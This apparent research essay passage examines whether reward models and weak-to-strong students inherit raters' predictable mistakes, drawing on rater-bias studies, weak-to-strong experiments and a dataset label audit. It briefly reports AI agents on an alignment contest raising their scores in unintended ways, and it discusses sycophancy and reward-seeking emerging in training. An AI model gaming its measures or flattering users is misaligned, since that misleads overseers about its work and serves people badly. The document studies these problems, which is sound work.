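The tax example involves a strong mistake on a few questions. A weak tendency across many questions works differently. For example, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that raters working under sustained stress may start to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and validation. They have not measured this effect in preference data, and their numbers are illustrative too.

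In one of their cases, stressed raters produce 20% of the labels, and stress raises the probability of choosing one kind of answer by 15 percentage points. The overall rate therefore rises by 3 points. If it was 50% before, a reward model that fits the new rate of 53% exactly will raise the score difference from zero to

$$\ln\frac{0.53}{0.47}\approx 0.12$$

For comparison, switching from the intended function to the rater function on a tax question changes the score difference by 2.77, about 23 times as much.

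A function that stays at 50% has an extra loss of only 0.0026 bits per comparison, about 460 times less than the 1.2 bits on a tax question, because the extra loss from a small shift grows with the square of the shift. Even if every comparison in the dataset had this shift, a rule that takes 60 bits to specify would need about 23,000 comparisons to make up for its added complexity, and a function that takes 1,000 bits would need about 385,000. A modest prior could therefore outweigh a bias of this size for a long time. But the expected gradient is −0.03, only 20 times smaller than in the tax example, so the scores can still drift if nothing in training keeps them fixed.

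Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that averaging would not remove this shift even if the raters were independent. Correlation between raters leaves the expected shift at 3 points but makes any estimate of it less precise. With clusters of 200 raters and a correlation of 0.1 within each cluster, 1,000 raters provide only as much independent information as about 48. If ten such clusters had labelled the tax questions, with one label per rater, the typical chance variation in the loss gap would grow from about 70 bits to about 330, while the expected gap would still be 2,400 bits.

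### From bits to gradient descent

Bayesian updating compares complete functions, weighing each by its prior and its fit, whereas gradient descent changes a single network in small steps. Predictable errors still push in the same direction, away from the intended function, and random errors still produce no push when confidence is calibrated. As in Bayesian updating, the size of the effect depends on how common the mistake is. The expected gradient is −0.6 on a tax question but only −0.012 per comparison averaged over the whole dataset.

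The break-even points do not carry over exactly to a trained network, because the number of comparisons needed can change with the step size even when the length of the rule does not. Suppose a network already scores answers as the intended function does and contains a feature that is active on these tax questions. It only has to learn one number, a bonus for the wrong answer, and the ranking reverses when the bonus reaches 1.39. If each label moves the bonus by 0.01 times the gradient, this takes about 310 tax questions, or 15,600 comparisons in all. With a step size of 0.001 it takes about 156,000 comparisons, so a single pass through 100,000 would typically end with the right answer still ranked higher.

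A network without such a feature would first have to build one, which could take much longer. The same weights also affect its scores on other questions, so a change that helps with tax may raise the loss elsewhere. Developers can also deliberately limit how far the network moves by penalising the squared distance between its weights and their starting values, which acts like a Gaussian prior centred on the original network. It is much less clear what sets the prior in ordinary training.

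Shapira and colleagues give a partial guarantee for reward models that cannot match the raters exactly. The average reward still favours agreement if the raters' average log-odds in favour of it exceed a margin that grows with the model's average error in predicting their choices. However, the result concerns the best scores the loss allows, and a short training run may stop well before reaching them. Experiments that plant known mistakes in the labels can test how far actual training gets.

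The comparison with Bayesian updating is even looser when the assistant learns from the scores. Every preference label affects the reward model, whatever that model currently prefers, but reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the assistant tries. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* notes that many models probably finish training without learning some tricks that would have earned more reward, because they never tried them. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the strategies a model starts with can influence which ones it ends up using.

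*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training produces reward-seeking, in which an AI reasons about how to get reward and acts on that reasoning. A model that rarely reasons this way at the start can still end up doing so if its training tasks are varied enough. The number of tasks needed follows roughly a power law in the initial probability, so each halving of that probability multiplies the number by a roughly constant factor. By contrast, in the Bayesian version of the tax example, halving the rater function's prior would require only one more bit of evidence, or about 42 more comparisons.

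The toy model also depends on how quickly each way of reasoning improves with practice and how well it transfers between tasks, but the loss-gap formula includes neither factor. The toy model's author calls several of its assumptions unrealistic and proposes testing them in simple language models. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers can use it to check qualitative arguments of this kind against measurements from real training runs.

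## How often do real raters err in predictable ways?

The tax example assumed that raters choose the wrong answer 80% of the time on a recognisable class of questions. Studies of real raters seldom produce such a clear number, partly because researchers identify errors in different ways. Some compare raters' verdicts with facts anyone can look up. Others find judgements that raters might take back if they knew more, or cases where the same person rates the same thing differently. The argument depends on predictable errors, and not all of these findings show them.

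### Mistakes about checkable facts

Confident wording makes factual errors harder to notice. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in tones ranging from cautious and uncertain to authoritative and persuasive. Crowd workers marked whether each answer contained a factual error, with instructions to check claims on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked 300 of the answers themselves.

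| Tone | Crowd workers found errors in | Researchers found errors in | Errors missed, if every flag was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% of answers | 12.5% | about 43% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | about 79% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | about 91% |

The figures come from only about 60 answers per tone, and the researchers concede that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased. But the gap for assertive answers is far too large to be sampling error. The crowd figures use the most common verdict among several workers for each answer, so the mistake is shared among workers. The pay rates suggest that a typical worker spent less than three minutes on a pair of answers, which left little time to look things up.

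Raters can miss an error without preferring the wrong answer. When Hosking and colleagues asked other workers for overall quality scores, factual errors lowered the scores, but much less than refusals to answer. More assertive answers tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.68, but this may be because good answers sound more assertive. The study did not measure how often people choose a confident wrong answer over a cautious right one.

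Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, came closer to that comparison. They collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowd workers two replies to a user who believed one of them. One reply corrected the user and explained why, and the other agreed persuasively. Five workers judged each pair without internet access. They usually preferred the correction, but less often for harder misconceptions. The workers were judging replies to someone else, so the experiment measured whether a persuasive falsehood could fool a third party, not whether people like being agreed with. The test was also harsh, because the researchers had picked each persuasive reply from 4,096 attempts using a model trained to predict human preferences.

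Later evidence comes from people judging answers to their own questions. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 12,652 votes on a public website where users put a question to two anonymous chatbots with web search and chose the better answer. For about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. In a Bradley–Terry model of the votes, the coefficient was 0.285 for citations that supported their claims and 0.273 for irrelevant citations. An increase of one unit in either, on the study's normalised scale, would raise an answer's chance of winning an otherwise even vote to about 57%. Citations that contradicted their claims had no significant effect.

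A voter can check whether a cited page supports a claim, so taking an irrelevant citation as support is a mistake. The votes do not prove that voters made this mistake, because answers with many irrelevant citations may have been better in other ways, and Miroyan and colleagues describe their analysis as purely correlational. Still, the number of citations is visible in the text, and a reward model could easily learn to count them.

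### Judgements that raters might take back

Other judgements can't be checked against a fact but might change on reflection. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people in total. In the first, each participant imagined having written a post about a personal conflict, taken from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Participants then read a randomly chosen AI reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum. In the second, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either flattering or not. In both experiments, people rated the flattering replies about 9% higher in quality.

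Because the assignment was random, the replies caused the difference in ratings. It is less clear whether the higher ratings were mistakes. The forum's verdict is a consensus among strangers, and nobody had judged the participants' own conflicts. Each participant also saw only one kind of reply, and someone comparing the two might choose differently.

Cheng and colleagues did not report the obvious check, which would be to ask participants to rate the replies again after some reflection, perhaps after hearing the other person's side. Their results suggest that waiting a few minutes would not be enough, because the flattering replies also made people surer that they had been right, and participants would use that opinion to judge the replies. The increase was about two points on a seven-point scale in the first experiment and one point in the second.

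Raters can also rely on false beliefs about the system they are training. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) asked people to compare 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. All the driving was legal, but one car in each pair saved time in a way that could end badly if it made a mistake, while the other took longer and left more room for error. Before the comparisons, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither.

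People who had seen the crash chose the cautious driving more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If you drew one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash would be 31 percentage points more likely than the other to have leaned further towards caution. Each group had 46 people who passed the attention checks, and the analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence. Neither group differed significantly from the control group.

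Preferring the faster route is reasonable if the car will drive it well, but a dangerous error if it won't. Raters would presumably change this judgement if they learned the car's true abilities. The error would also be systematic if a developer showed every rater the same misleading demonstration. Dandekar and colleagues therefore recommend telling raters about an agent's known limitations.

### Inconsistent raters

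People sometimes give the same chatbot response very different ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which one person scored an identical exchange with a chatbot more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 as ratings without any real preference behind them. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In another 14 cases, the rater seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model as 87 once and 54 another time, perhaps because it can look either balanced or evasive.

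The same researchers studied a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI were. Some requests were rewordings of others, and 16.7% of the ratings on these differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful flipped for 18.6% of requests.

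That figure is consistent with systematic error but does not prove it. Random mistakes should mostly cancel out, and the inconsistent raters did lean in one direction. Their harm ratings were about 13 points lower on average, and inconsistency correlated at −0.65 with a person's average rating. But nobody knows how harmful the requests really were, so the flips do not show which majority was right. Part of the correlation could also be arithmetic, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing any large group of raters will also flip some close votes.

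Even a real bias towards permissiveness might not affect training. If it lowered every rating by the same amount, it would cancel out whenever a rater compared two items. The bias would favour the rater function only if it were stronger for some recognisable kinds of request, such as those in technical language. The reactor example may be a case of this, but one person's swing between 0 and 100 could equally be noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

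Some careless labels are perfectly regular but still harmless. *Judging the Judges* (2026) includes a small study of formatting in which one volunteer chose "Response 1" for all 30 pairs, with the same confidence each time. Anyone who knew the order of the answers could predict this volunteer's choices. A standard reward model is not given the order, so if the order is random, these labels are noise to it.

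### Mistakes or tastes?

Many supposed rater biases may simply be things people like. Someone who prefers a longer answer may want the extra detail, and someone who prefers bullet points may find them easier to read. If so, a model that learns these preferences has learned part of what the developers wanted. This objection is strongest for agreement with the user, because agreeing is correct when the user is right.

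The best-known evidence that raters favour answers that agree with the user comes from another part of the study by Sharma and colleagues. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, a public dataset of crowd workers' choices released by the AI company Anthropic. They had GPT-4 describe each pair using 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, then fitted a statistical model to predict the workers' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Workers also tended to prefer truthful answers. The analysis controlled for truthfulness as GPT-4 judged it, but did not separate users who were right from users who were wrong.

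Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) made that separation in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used a language model to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The model's judgments of inappropriate agreement matched those of human reviewers about 92% of the time. They applied this method to hh-rlhf, to votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and to Community Alignment, a dataset from raters in five countries. The table gives the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer agreed more with the user, minus the share in which it agreed less.

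| User's claim | hh-rlhf | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Factual and valid | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Moral or interpersonal, contested | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Moral or interpersonal, invalid | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak. When one answer in a pair agreed more than the other, raters chose it about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. At the 59% rate, a function that predicted 50% for such pairs would lose only about 0.02 bits per pair, compared with 1.2 bits per question in the tax example. Much of the preference is also for agreement with valid claims, which is not an error.

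The last row is the one that matters for the argument, and its results differ between datasets. Chatbot Arena voters strongly favoured answers that endorsed invalid moral claims, while raters for Community Alignment slightly favoured answers that did not. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the difference may partly reflect the raters' roles, since Chatbot Arena voters pick whatever they personally like and the others may have judged with questions of value in mind. This counts against a universal human weakness for flattery, but a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes can still learn those voters' habits.

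Evidence on length is similarly mixed. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines a dataset in which chosen answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which reviews earlier studies, also describes the length skew in preference data as slight, but notes that adjusting for length can substantially reorder model rankings. On Search Arena the length coefficient was 0.334, so an answer one unit longer would win about 58% of otherwise even votes. For simple factual questions the coefficient was only 0.156. Voters who liked length for its own sake should have favoured it as strongly there, so some of the preference probably reflects what people need from an answer.

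Raters with expert knowledge seem to care less about length. *SciArena* (2025) describes a similar website where researchers compare answers to scientific questions, and reports a length coefficient of 0.141, compared with 0.25 for Chatbot Arena. Hou, Daumé and colleagues reanalysed 12,249 of these comparisons, made by 102 researchers, in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026). After they controlled for which models wrote the answers and how much unique content each answer contained, length had no significant effect, but unique content did. The apparent preference for length may therefore partly be a preference for content, which is not really an error.

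There is less research on formatting. In *Judging the Judges*, the two remaining annotators chose the answer with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, in 57% of their 60 verdicts, a sample too small to tell a mild preference from none. *Judging the Judges* counts a preference as bias when an AI judge has it and human readers do not. That definition is sensible for testing AI judges, but it cannot reveal a mistake that humans make.

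Agreement between raters also matters, because a reward model can only predict a preference that raters share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports how often three people agreed on pairs of answers designed to test particular features, counting a two-to-one vote as two-thirds agreement. The rates were 86% for vagueness, 81% for structure, 77% for jargon, 74% for flattery and 72% for length. Three people choosing at random would average 75% on this measure. Raters therefore seem to have largely shared a view about vagueness, but there is little sign that they shared one about flattery or length.

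### What could tell a mistake from a taste?

One way to apply Harsanyi's distinction between actual and informed preferences is to give raters the facts they lacked and see what they then prefer. The comparison that comes closest to this is between the two groups who judged citations, Search Arena's users and SciArena's researchers. Search Arena's users rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. The researchers on SciArena had access to the cited sources and, according to *SciArena*, clearly preferred citations that supported the claims. Hou and colleagues found that these researchers also preferred fewer citations. An answer's chance of being chosen fell by 3.5 percentage points with a one-standard-deviation increase in its lead in number of citations, and rose by 1.8 points with the same increase in the diversity of its sources. A much smaller dataset of 169 comparisons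 by people with doctoral-level expertise showed the same pattern.

This makes it plausible that the public's liking for irrelevant citations is a mistake that better-informed people would not make. It is not conclusive, because the two groups differed in more than their knowledge of the sources: they asked different questions, saw answers from different systems, and researchers may be stricter about citations in general.

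A cleaner experiment would ask people to choose between two answers, tell them which claims were false or which citations were irrelevant, and then ask them to choose again. A control group would choose again without the new information, because people often change their minds for no reason. The two-month review by Chew and colleagues was similar, but it covered pairs of sentences rather than chatbot answers. None of the preference studies above reports such an experiment.

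Testing whether people repeat their choices cannot show whether those choices are correct. Ghafouri and colleagues treat stability over time and across different wordings as signs of a genuine preference. A rater with a firm misconception would pass both tests while making the kind of systematic error this argument is about.

### Which errors does the argument need?

Errors about checkable facts support the premise most directly, because they are mistakes by almost any standard, many raters share them, and some occur alongside features that a model can detect, such as a confident tone. The studies of wording and of misconceptions show that human judgements contain such errors, but not how often the errors decide a preference label in the data that companies use, most of which remains private.

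The size of the errors matters too, because the two functions rank answers differently only where most raters choose the worse one, and most measured tendencies are too weak to cause that often. A bias towards length or agreement that raises an answer's chance of being chosen from 50% to 58% will decide a comparison between nearly equal answers, but will rarely make most raters choose a clearly worse one. Raters are most likely to make strong, regular mistakes when they have no time or means to check confident falsehoods. The crowd workers missed about nine in ten such errors, which left them to choose by tone, length and other surface features.

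Inconsistency supports the argument only where it follows a pattern in the text, and most of it probably does not.

When the intended target is people's idealised preferences, the relevant errors are judgements that people would take back on reflection, and the evidence for these is thinnest. The flattery experiments show that people give higher ratings to replies that may serve them badly, and the driving study shows that beliefs about a system can influence choices between its actions. These count as errors only if the same people would choose differently once better informed, which would still have to be shown.

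## Do models trained on flawed labels copy the flaws?

The loss favours copying raters' predictable mistakes, but only experiments can show how much models copy them in practice. The experiments below all use fixed sets of labels, so they don't cover what happens when people rate answers that the model itself writes.

### Small models in place of raters

Most later work builds on an experiment that OpenAI published in December 2023. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) wanted to know what would happen if people had to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. To simulate this, they had a small language model supervise a large one.

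They first fine-tuned a small model on correct labels, meaning that they continued its training on one particular task. This weak supervisor then labelled new examples and got some of them wrong. The researchers fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels. They also fine-tuned a separate copy of the large model on correct labels, to get a ceiling for what the student could achieve. They summarised each result as the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

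$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's accuracy}-\text{supervisor's accuracy}}{\text{ceiling accuracy}-\text{supervisor's accuracy}}$$

If the supervisor gets 60% of test questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. The supervisor plays the rater in this experiment, so a student that learned the rater function would reproduce all the supervisor's answers, mistakes included, and have a PGR of 0.

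The models came from the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but the margin varied widely. On 22 language datasets, covering topics such as science, ethics and common sense, the largest students often had a PGR above 50%. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in size. When students predicted the human preference labels that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, the PGR was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%.

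The reward-modelling result is the closest to real practice, but the "correct" labels in this task were the human raters' choices, including any mistakes. Even a PGR of 100% would mean only that the student had recovered those choices from a small model's imperfect imitation of them, not that it had learned which answers are good.

### Equal accuracy, different mistakes

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues varied the kind of mistake while holding label accuracy constant. They ran a mid-sized model on a dataset of science questions and recorded the list of numbers it computed internally for each question. They then trained simple classifiers that turn a weighted sum of these numbers into a yes or no. The weak classifiers could use only the first part of each list. The student could use all of it, so it could reproduce a weak classifier exactly by ignoring the rest.

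Student models trained on these weak labels were barely more accurate than the labels. They agreed with the labels much more often than the labels were right, so they must have shared many of the mistakes. The researchers then made labels of the same accuracy by flipping correct labels at random. Student models trained on those were substantially more accurate than their labels.

They also combined the two kinds of mistake by randomly flipping some of the labels from a weak classifier that used 300 of the numbers. The student was about as accurate as this classifier had been before the flips. It had removed the random mistakes but kept the predictable ones, as we would expect from the loss-gap calculation.

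The same researchers also planted errors in the language datasets and fine-tuned whole models on them. In one version they flipped the labels of the longest questions, in another those of the shortest, and in others they chose questions by the ceiling model's confidence. Students' results varied widely even though every set of labels had the same accuracy. When the longest questions had the wrong labels, students learned the mistakes much faster than they learned a real weak model's mistakes. A rule such as "on the longest questions, give the opposite answer" is a short target-plus-error rule. With random flips, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

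In the most extreme test, the researchers added a sentence to every question that gave the supervisor's verdict as somebody's opinion and asked what the model thought. The student could then match its training labels by repeating one word. Average PGR fell to 0.002, from about 0.2 on the original tasks. This confirms that a student will copy its supervisor when copying is the easiest way to fit the labels. The test doesn't measure how easily a model could predict real raters, who don't write their verdicts into the question.

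### Larger students copied fewer mistakes

Other results from the same study count against the argument. When the supervisor's label was wrong, larger students agreed with it less often than smaller ones. This surprised Burns and colleagues, because the larger models had more capacity to fit the labels and training rewarded all of them for doing so. They suggest that a smaller model's errors may be hard for a pretrained model to fit from limited data. If so, the argument's third premise partly fails here, because the student can't predict many of the mistakes, which then act like noise.

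Larger students still shared some of the errors. Under ordinary fine-tuning, students often agreed with the supervisor more than a student that was always right would have. The students may have made some of these shared mistakes anyway.

The amount of training also mattered. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell, well before the end of the first pass through the examples. It seems to have learned the task first and the supervisor's mistakes later. Stopping at peak accuracy would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding the peak requires correct labels. Burns and colleagues note that with unlimited data, fitting the weak labels should produce perfect imitation of the supervisor and a PGR of zero. The results from short runs may therefore not hold for a developer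 who keeps adding labels from the same raters.

Fine-tuning on flawed labels did not remove information about the right answers from the network. A linear probe, which is a simple classifier that uses a network's internal numbers, reached 72% accuracy on the original model when trained on correct labels. After the model was fine-tuned on weak labels, the same kind of probe reached 78%, close to the 82% from fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels. A model can apparently get better at representing the truth while its answers copy some of the supervisor's mistakes.

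Burns and colleagues used this knowledge by adding a confidence loss, an extra training term that strengthens the student's own predictions even when they contradict the weak labels. With the smallest supervisor and largest student, the added loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students copied fewer mistakes, and in a few cases they matched the correct answers more closely than they matched their training labels.

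A simplified version of the tax example shows how this could work. Suppose the extra term treats the answer the student currently favours as a second label, which counts as much as the raters' label. Raters still choose the wrong answer 80% of the time. A student that favours the right answer will move towards giving the wrong one a probability of 0.5 × 80% = 40%, so the right answer stays ahead. But a student that favours the wrong answer will move towards giving it a probability of 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 100% = 90%. The extra term therefore preserves the student's initial answer, whether or not it is correct.

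In the experiments, the confidence loss helped most when the student was much stronger than its supervisor, but did slightly worse than ordinary training for smaller students. It also did little when the question included the supervisor's verdict, where average PGR reached only 0.046. Standard remedies for noisy labels, such as a loss function designed to tolerate them, did not help, perhaps because the supervisor's mistakes weren't random.

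Later methods have done better on some tests. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a network that uses the supervisor's internal activity to predict which of the supervisor's labels are correct, so that the student can train on only those. Developers can't observe a human rater's internal activity in this way.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a contest on a chat dataset, with two small open models from the Qwen family as supervisor and student. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude reached 0.97 after five more days. But Anthropic reports that the agents sometimes raised their scores in unintended ways, and warns about overfitting to the measure. According to the headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the results "vanished in production".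 The 0.97 may not hold for other models, let alone for human raters.

### Which mistakes does a student inherit?

Theoretical work on simpler models helps explain these mixed results. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, studied students that learn by linear methods and aim to minimise squared error. In their main case, the student can represent some patterns in the data and not others, which splits the supervisor's error into two parts. Call the part that the student can represent $e_{\text{in}}$ and the rest $e_{\text{out}}$. The correct answers may also contain patterns that the student can't represent, $f_{\text{out}}$. With unlimited data, the average squared errors are

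$$\text{supervisor}=\|e_{\text{in}}\|^2+\|e_{\text{out}}\|^2,\qquad \text{student}=\|e_{\text{in}}\|^2+\|f_{\text{out}}\|^2$$

The student copies all of $e_{\text{in}}$ and none of $e_{\text{out}}$. For example, if a supervisor overrates long answers and the student can represent length, the student copies that bias in full. The student is more accurate than the supervisor only if the errors it filters out are larger than the part of the truth it cannot learn.

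One of Li and Cai's examples compares two worlds in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 3 in one world and 6 in the other, depending on whether it can represent the largest part of the supervisors' error. Raters' accuracy alone is therefore not enough to predict what a model will learn from them.

In this theory, greater capacity can make copying worse. A student that can represent more patterns learns more of the truth but also more of the supervisor's errors, and one that can represent everything copies the supervisor exactly. Burns and colleagues found the opposite trend in language models. The two results are compatible because the formula assumes a linear method and unlimited data, whereas fine-tuning a language model is not linear, and these models trained briefly and started with a great deal of knowledge.

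Li and Cai also prove that developers cannot always tell from unlabelled data whether training will help. They construct two cases with the same supervisors' labels and the same student predictions but different correct answers. Training on a supervisor's labels lowers the average squared error from 11.25 to 8.25 in one case and raises it from 3.25 to 4.25 in the other. A developer would need some correct answers to tell which case applied.

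Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, identify three ways a student can outperform its teacher. One involves ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. If the teacher's penalty is too weak, the teacher fits some of the noise in its own training data, and a student with a suitable penalty can smooth out that noise. If the teacher's penalty is already at or above the best value, a student with the same kind of penalty can't beat it. But a student whose penalty suits the task better can beat even a well-tuned teacher.

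The remaining mechanism is closer to the hope behind weak-to-strong training. A teacher may learn only the easy part of a task, while the student has already learned the hard part in earlier training. The student can learn the easy part from the teacher's labels and keep what it knew about the hard part. Here the labels mainly show the student which task to do.

Measurements on real models give some support to this picture. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained 12 supervisor-student pairs on 15 language tasks, using the confidence loss. On test questions that the supervisor got wrong and the ceiling model got right, the student answered 71.9% correctly, so it often recovered knowledge that the supervisor lacked.

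Students also gained more on tasks where their mistakes differed from the supervisor's before training. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, though it weakened to −0.35 once the researchers controlled for the gap in accuracy. When a student already shares a supervisor's mistake, the wrong label matches the answer it would have given anyway. Goel and colleagues also compared 130 language models and found that more capable ones make more similar mistakes. If that trend continues as AI labellers replace people, strong models may correct fewer of the labellers' mistakes.

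### Random swaps and biased ratings in preference data

The experiments so far mostly concern questions with a right answer. In preference data, random mistakes mainly weaken a reward model's scores. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports an experiment that swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random share of pairs from hh-rlhf, a public dataset of crowd workers' choices. Swapping about 16% of pairs halved the average score difference between the two answers for one small reward model. For a model 23 times larger, it took about 33%.

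The Bradley–Terry formula predicts something in this range. If raters choose the better answer 80% of the time, swapping 22% of the labels at random lowers that rate to 67%. This halves the score difference, but the better answer still scores higher.

With half of the pairs swapped, the labels contain no information about which answer raters preferred. Yet a reward model trained on them still gave scores that followed answer length. This suggests that a reward model's length bias need not come from the raters. It could come from the network's earlier training or from how it processes text.

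Some systematic errors also seem harmless. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models stayed about as accurate when the training ratings were systematically shifted, but became moderately less accurate when half of the labels were made random. A uniform shift cancels out when answers are compared, so this result is not a counterexample to the claim that models copy systematic errors. By contrast, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect the biases of stressed raters to be concentrated in certain kinds of question, and predict that reward models will learn them.

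Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, compared the effects of biased and random ratings. They had a language model play 14 characters, such as a child, a professor and a chief executive, who scored answers from 0 to 10. They then trained a small model to predict these scores from the verdicts of ten AI judges. The small model explained about 58% of the variation in the scores with clean data, and still more than 50% when 30% of the raters scored with random noise. When half of the raters were consistently too harsh or too generous, or avoided extreme scores, the figure fell below 40%.

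This fits the idea that models learn systematic errors more readily than random ones, but the evidence is weak. The two figures come from different levels of contamination, and explained variation falls when every prediction is too high by the same amount, even if the ranking of the answers doesn't change.

### Real human mistakes in a large dataset

An audit from October 2026 is a better test because it examined mistakes people had made, not ones planted by an experimenter. RVL-CDIP is a collection of 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. Each page is labelled by type, such as letter, memo or invoice, and library staff probably assigned the labels. For *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) had seven volunteers check every page against written criteria over about two years. They concluded that about 10.5% of the labels were wrong.

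Many of these mistakes were systematic. When the reviewers could give a mislabelled "letter" a better label, that label was "memo" 84% of the time. Placeholder pages reading "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE" were usually labelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that Larson and Leach trained on the original labels called every such page in the test set an advertisement, including 11 pages that had other labels.

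The table compares two models on the 1,166 test pages where the audit found a wrong label and a clear correction. LayoutLMv3 is a neural network that uses a page's words, layout and image, while the simpler classifier uses only the words. The last two columns give each model's accuracy on 1,002 mostly newer documents from other sources.

| Model | Predicted the original wrong label | Predicted the corrected label | Other documents, after training on original labels | Other documents, after training on corrected labels |
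|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv3 | 75.8% | 15.7% | 83.7% | 97.2% |
| Simple word-based classifier | 56.8% | 34.6% | 84.6% | 85.7% |

Both models reproduced the wrong label more often than they gave the right one, and the more accurate model did so more often. LayoutLMv3 and Donut, the two models that scored highest on the original labels, were the only two whose scores fell when the researchers corrected the test labels. LayoutLMv3 was 94.8% accurate by the original labels, so a developer who had only those labels would have seen little sign of a problem.

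The size of the effect is surprising because most pages of each type had the right label. By the audit's counts, only about one memo in eight had the label "letter". A model that had learned only what a typical memo looks like would have classified the mislabelled ones as memos too. To reproduce the mistakes, models needed some way to distinguish the pages the original labellers had got wrong.

Identification codes stamped on the pages during the lawsuits were one such clue. Documents with nearby numbers tended to have the same label, and a classifier that used only the codes reached 69% accuracy. Erasing the codes lowered image models' agreement with the original labels by 2 to 4 percentage points on most pages, but by 12 to 18 points on pages that the reviewers could not assign to a single category. Larson and Leach conclude that models used the codes mostly to reproduce labels that the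 page's content did not support. This is close to the behaviour that Christiano feared, since the codes helped to predict what the labelling process had produced. But the models could do this by learning a correlation between codes and labels, without modelling the labellers.

Larson and Leach wrote their own criteria for what counts as a wrong label, because the original dataset had none, and they acknowledge that the line between letters and memos is often unclear. The results on other documents make it hard to dismiss the errors as a difference in convention, because the researchers included only clear examples of each type. Most of LayoutLMv3's gain on these documents came from handwritten pages. The versions trained on the original labels recognised between 16% and 31% of the handwritten pages, and the versions trained on corrected labels recognised 93%.

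Larger language models copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, but the better document model copied more. The document models had 320,000 training examples from which to learn the mistakes, which followed habits and filing patterns that showed on the page. LayoutLMv3 also had access to the layout and the image, which gave it more clues than the word-based classifier had. The audit shows that a better model can be better at finding whatever predicts the mistakes, but it doesn't prove that capability in general increases copying.

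### Will people's mistakes be easier to copy?

Burns and colleagues warn that their setup may understate how much of a problem imitation will become. Their student models had never learned to predict small language models, whereas models trained on human writing get a lot of practice predicting people. A future system might therefore easily imitate its human supervisors and give answers only as good as theirs.

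Evidence from 2025 suggests that models were not yet very good at predicting human mistakes. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (2025) reports tests of whether language models could predict students' wrong answers to maths questions. One model solved 92.4% of the questions but predicted only 66.3% of the wrong answers, and another solved 74.1% but predicted only 40.6%. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 also struggled. Much stronger models have appeared since. Training also helped, and a small model trained for the task approached the performance of far larger ones. A reward model is trained similarly, on thousands of examples of what raters choose.

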